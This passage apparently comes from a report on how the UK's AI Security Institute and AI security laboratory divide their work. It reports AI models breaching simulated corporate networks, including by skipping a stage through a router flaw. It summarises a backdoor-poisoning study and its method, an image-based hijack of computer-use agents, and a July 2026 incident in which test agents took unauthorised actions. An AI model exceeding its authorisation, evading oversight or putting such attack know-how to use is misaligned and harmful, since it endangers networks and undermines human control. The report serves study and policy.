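Cyber testing has grown the most visibly, though it too began before the renaming. The institute started with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a file. By 2026 it had 95 challenges. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the hardest ones and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

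Such puzzles are short and have no defenders. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk dated five days before the Munich announcement, Ghanem (2025) described the institute's move to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

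The institute also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had improved faster than even that estimate.

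The institute has tested open models and foreign ones, as Kyle instructed. It found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

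The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately vulnerable path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, stresses that Zero Energy did not.

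The network had separate zones for corporate, management and research computers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitored each machine for intrusions. A model started with a connection to the network but no password. It had to take over the research zone by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account, and it received no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
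|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

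*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the public could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute had disabled one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

A more important problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Because the models skipped a stage the designers had intended, their perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the models could complete the range as designed. The scores are still strong evidence of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The NCSC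 responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences.

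## How the laboratory and the institute divide the work, before and after July 2026

The institute could run the Zero Energy test because it had OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The laboratory has never announced such access, which is probably the most important practical difference between the two bodies.

### A directorate and a partnership

The AI Security Institute describes itself as "a directorate", the civil service's term for a large unit inside a department. It has no separate legal existence, and ministers can direct its work. Ministers cannot direct the laboratory's partners outside government in the same way, and can influence those partners' work mainly through funding.

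| | The laboratory | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public-private partnership | Directorate of a government department |
| Government sponsor | Launched by the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office | DSIT until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office |
| Size | Ten doctorates and a team of nine by May 2025, plus work at other universities | More than 100 technical staff |
| Unreleased models | No access announced | Access by voluntary agreement with developers |
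| Methods | University research, challenges for small companies | Automated tests, probing by experts, simulated networks, grants |
| Outputs | Papers, trained researchers, security products | Test results, advice to ministers, testing software, draft standards |
| Main audience | Organisations that build or use AI, and security companies | Ministers, security agencies and developers of frontier AI |

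According to its research agenda, AISI aims to keep officials in Britain and allied countries informed, turn its findings into standards, and test models for developers so that they can fix the problems it finds. The Laboratory for AI Security Research aims to shape how organisations develop and use AI "in real settings" and to bring security products to market. The laboratory's work would be more useful than the institute's to a hospital choosing an AI assistant, but less useful to a company deciding whether to release a new model.

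The institute also chooses its methods with the most capable models in mind. Automated tests are quick but often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so AISI also has specialists in cyber security and AI work together on a model to find out how little human help it needs to complete an attack. To study loss of control, it borrows techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

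### Threats to AI and threats from AI

Most of the laboratory's published subjects are threats to AI, and most of the risks on the institute's list are threats from AI, but neither body describes itself in those terms. The laboratory's mission covers both kinds of threat, and the institute was one of the laboratory's founding partners.

The institute also has a team that studies models' safeguards. When researchers try to talk a model out of refusing to help with a crime, they are attacking an AI system, so the work concerns the security of AI. It also concerns security from AI, because they do it out of concern about what a criminal could do with the model afterwards. The institute also plans to test whether an AI system could break into a developer's network and steal a model's weights, which would make AI both the attacker and the target.

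A study from October 2025 is a harder case for the rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training data an attacker has to corrupt to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in its input. The team came from the institute, the Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities.

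The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean data, the team trained 72 models.

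Earlier research had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, though 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

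Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless fault, and a subtler one might take more documents. The most capable commercial models are also thought to have many more than 13 billion weights, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant for them.

Under the simple rule, this study belongs to the laboratory because it concerns an attack on an AI system through its supply chain, but its first author, Alexandra Souly, worked at the institute. The laboratory may still have been involved, because it funds a team at the Turing Institute, and Ezzeldin Shereen of the Turing Institute worked on both this study and the one about doctored pages. It is uncertain whether the laboratory paid for any of the work on either study.

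The institute has also funded research on AI security, the laboratory's field. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) list a grant from the institute in the acknowledgements of *MIP against Agent*, a paper from Oxford, which has a leading role in the laboratory. They found that an attacker could use slightly altered images, which looked normal to a human user, to hijack agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Agents are one of the laboratory's three research subjects.

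Two public bodies that fund similar research at the same university could easily waste money by duplicating work. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the laboratory does not publish a list of its projects. However, AISI names the laboratory and the NCSC as its collaborators in working out which AI-assisted cyber attacks could do serious harm, which suggests that they cooperate before any tests are designed. Some duplication is also useful in security research, because a second team attacking the same system often finds a flaw the first missed.

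A more useful test is who can act on a result. Developers choose and filter training data, so the poisoning study fits the institute's role. The Oxford paper matters both to the companies that build agents and to the organisations that run them on their computers, so either the laboratory or the institute could reasonably have funded it.

The NCSC turns research into advice. Its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), published with American and other foreign agencies, advise the people who build AI systems on security from design to daily operation. The NCSC also helps the institute with its own security. After the July 2026 incident in which agents took unauthorised actions during a test, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes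 made with the NCSC's support: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design them. The institute resumed most of the paused evaluations around the start of October.

Dstl has a foot in both camps, as a founding partner of the laboratory and the institute's partner in assessing frontier AI.

### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week abolished DSIT, which Rishi Sunak had created three years earlier. In a written statement on 21 July, Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The government wanted each department to treat them as part of its own work.

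The official fact sheet, Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), followed a day later. Together with later reports, it gives this picture:

- The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute.
- A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) got an AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took online safety, telecoms and cyber security policy.
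- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science and emerging technology.

The fact sheet puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, while Ball reports that the OPMC, the new unit around Number 10, would be in charge of it. Both may be right, because the OPMC also houses the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. The institute's website still places it within DSIT, in the footer below *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), posted on 30 November.

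The fact sheet does not mention cyber security policy, but SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* reports that responsibility for it moved to DCMS. The title of the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) supports this, although in mid-September the government's website still listed the abolished Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the newsletter's publisher.

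Neither the fact sheet nor the passage Ball quotes from the written statement makes clear who sponsors the laboratory. The reorganisation may not have affected it much, since DSIT was only one of the founding partners and, according to Civil Service World, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office jointly announced the laboratory. If the Cabinet Office kept its role in the laboratory, it now oversees both the laboratory and the institute. If the laboratory moved with cyber policy, it answers to DCMS and is more separate from the institute than before.

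### Scattered responsibilities

Critics complained more about the number of departments now involved than about the institute's new home. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, told Ball that DCMS would run the government's AI incubator, the business department would handle AI adoption and preparedness, and the centre of government would keep the institute. Burnham had promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend Cabinet, but it was unclear how much of this work he would run. One consultant expected to get no work done with the government before September or October because of the reorganisation.

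In mid-September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been reassigned. But DSIT already had problems before the shake-up. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among them.

Grace Carter of the software company Elastic made the criticism that bears most directly on security. She told SC Media UK that AI had moved to the centre of government while cyber security had gone to a department whose name does not include it. She asked whether the two policies could stay coordinated, and what the split would mean for the institute and the NCSC, which depend on working closely together.

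The NCSC and the institute have continued to work together so far. The NCSC helped the institute with its tests in September, and in October they were jointly planning for incidents involving AI agents. This is not very surprising, because the NCSC never belonged to DSIT. Legislation is a better test of Carter's concern, because any rule about dangerous AI systems in the cyber security bill needs both DCMS, which is now responsible for the bill, and the Cabinet Office, which has the experts on frontier AI.

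The institute also lost a full-time leader that autumn. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which connects the two bodies. For personal reasons, she was giving up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser. The government had not yet chosen the prime minister's next AI adviser.

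### Loss of control as a matter of security

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he wanted the institute to take a significant role in technical standards.

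The Cabinet Office was more specific about the law in a press release the same day. It wrote that the government would explore stronger protections for hospitals, utilities and other essential services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The risks it was considering included loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses.

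In 2023 DSIT had treated loss of control as a kind of accident and defined AI security as protection from malicious people. Ministers were now considering loss of control under a cyber security law. This makes some practical sense, because if an AI agent disables a hospital's computers, the hospital needs much the same help whether a criminal sent the agent or the agent exceeded its instructions, and in the first hours staff may not know which happened.

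In a letter of 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go. They warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", in a passage that Burnham read aloud the next day and that Byrne (2026) printed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They added that they remained "highly uncertain".

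Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed four principles:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
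- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the last of these is clearly about an adversary. Burnham also discussed conventional security, telling the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. But he presented loss of control as a danger in its own right. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described the aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact" on "AI safety", bringing back the word that Kyle had removed from the institute's name.

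These statements widen the meaning of "security" in one respect. A body with "security" in its name now advises the prime minister on AI systems that might escape human control, and he has acted on its advice. The law does not reflect this wider meaning. In October the government promised only to "explore" the matter, and its summary of the cyber bill on 30 November covered data centres, IT suppliers and the reporting of attacks within 24 hours, but not loss of control.

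The wider meaning fits the laboratory less well. At its launch, Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty spoke of "detecting, disrupting and deterring adversaries", as Civil Service World reported. Researchers can detect and perhaps disrupt an AI system that is out of control, but deterrence only works on an opponent who fears the consequences.

### The debate over legal powers

The institute still depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and in September 2026 it lost that access for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. In October the Cabinet Office confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers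 and the American government.

The interruption strengthens the case for a legal right of access, since a voluntary promise offers little assurance if a foreign government can suspend it. But a British law might not have helped. An American company would have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and the American government has more power over it. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first, and the institute would lose its chance to examine it before release.

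Compulsion could also damage the cooperation that makes the tests useful. The institute needs more than a copy of a model, so it asks developers to switch off safeguards, answer technical questions and discuss faults they have not made public. A company that expects a fine may hand over only what the law requires. But Burnham's third principle is about independent checks, and the institute can hardly act as one if the companies it examines can end the examination.

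Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute reduce its dependence on early access. They want it to support the British firms that check AI systems for customers, known as the AI assurance industry, by developing its free testing software, Inspect, into a common standard and by helping to set requirements for government suppliers. They also want it to research ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what agents do. This would need a wider mandate from ministers.

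They advise the institute against becoming a research funder because that would overstretch its technical staff. It already funds research, as the Oxford paper and the Alignment Project show. If it followed their advice, bodies such as the laboratory would presumably do more of the work of paying universities to study attacks on AI, and the division of work would become clearer.

Ministers have not committed to a particular intervention. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

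At the Liaison Committee, Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had drawn on conversations with the companies, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. But his announcement that day kept to the voluntary approach. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.
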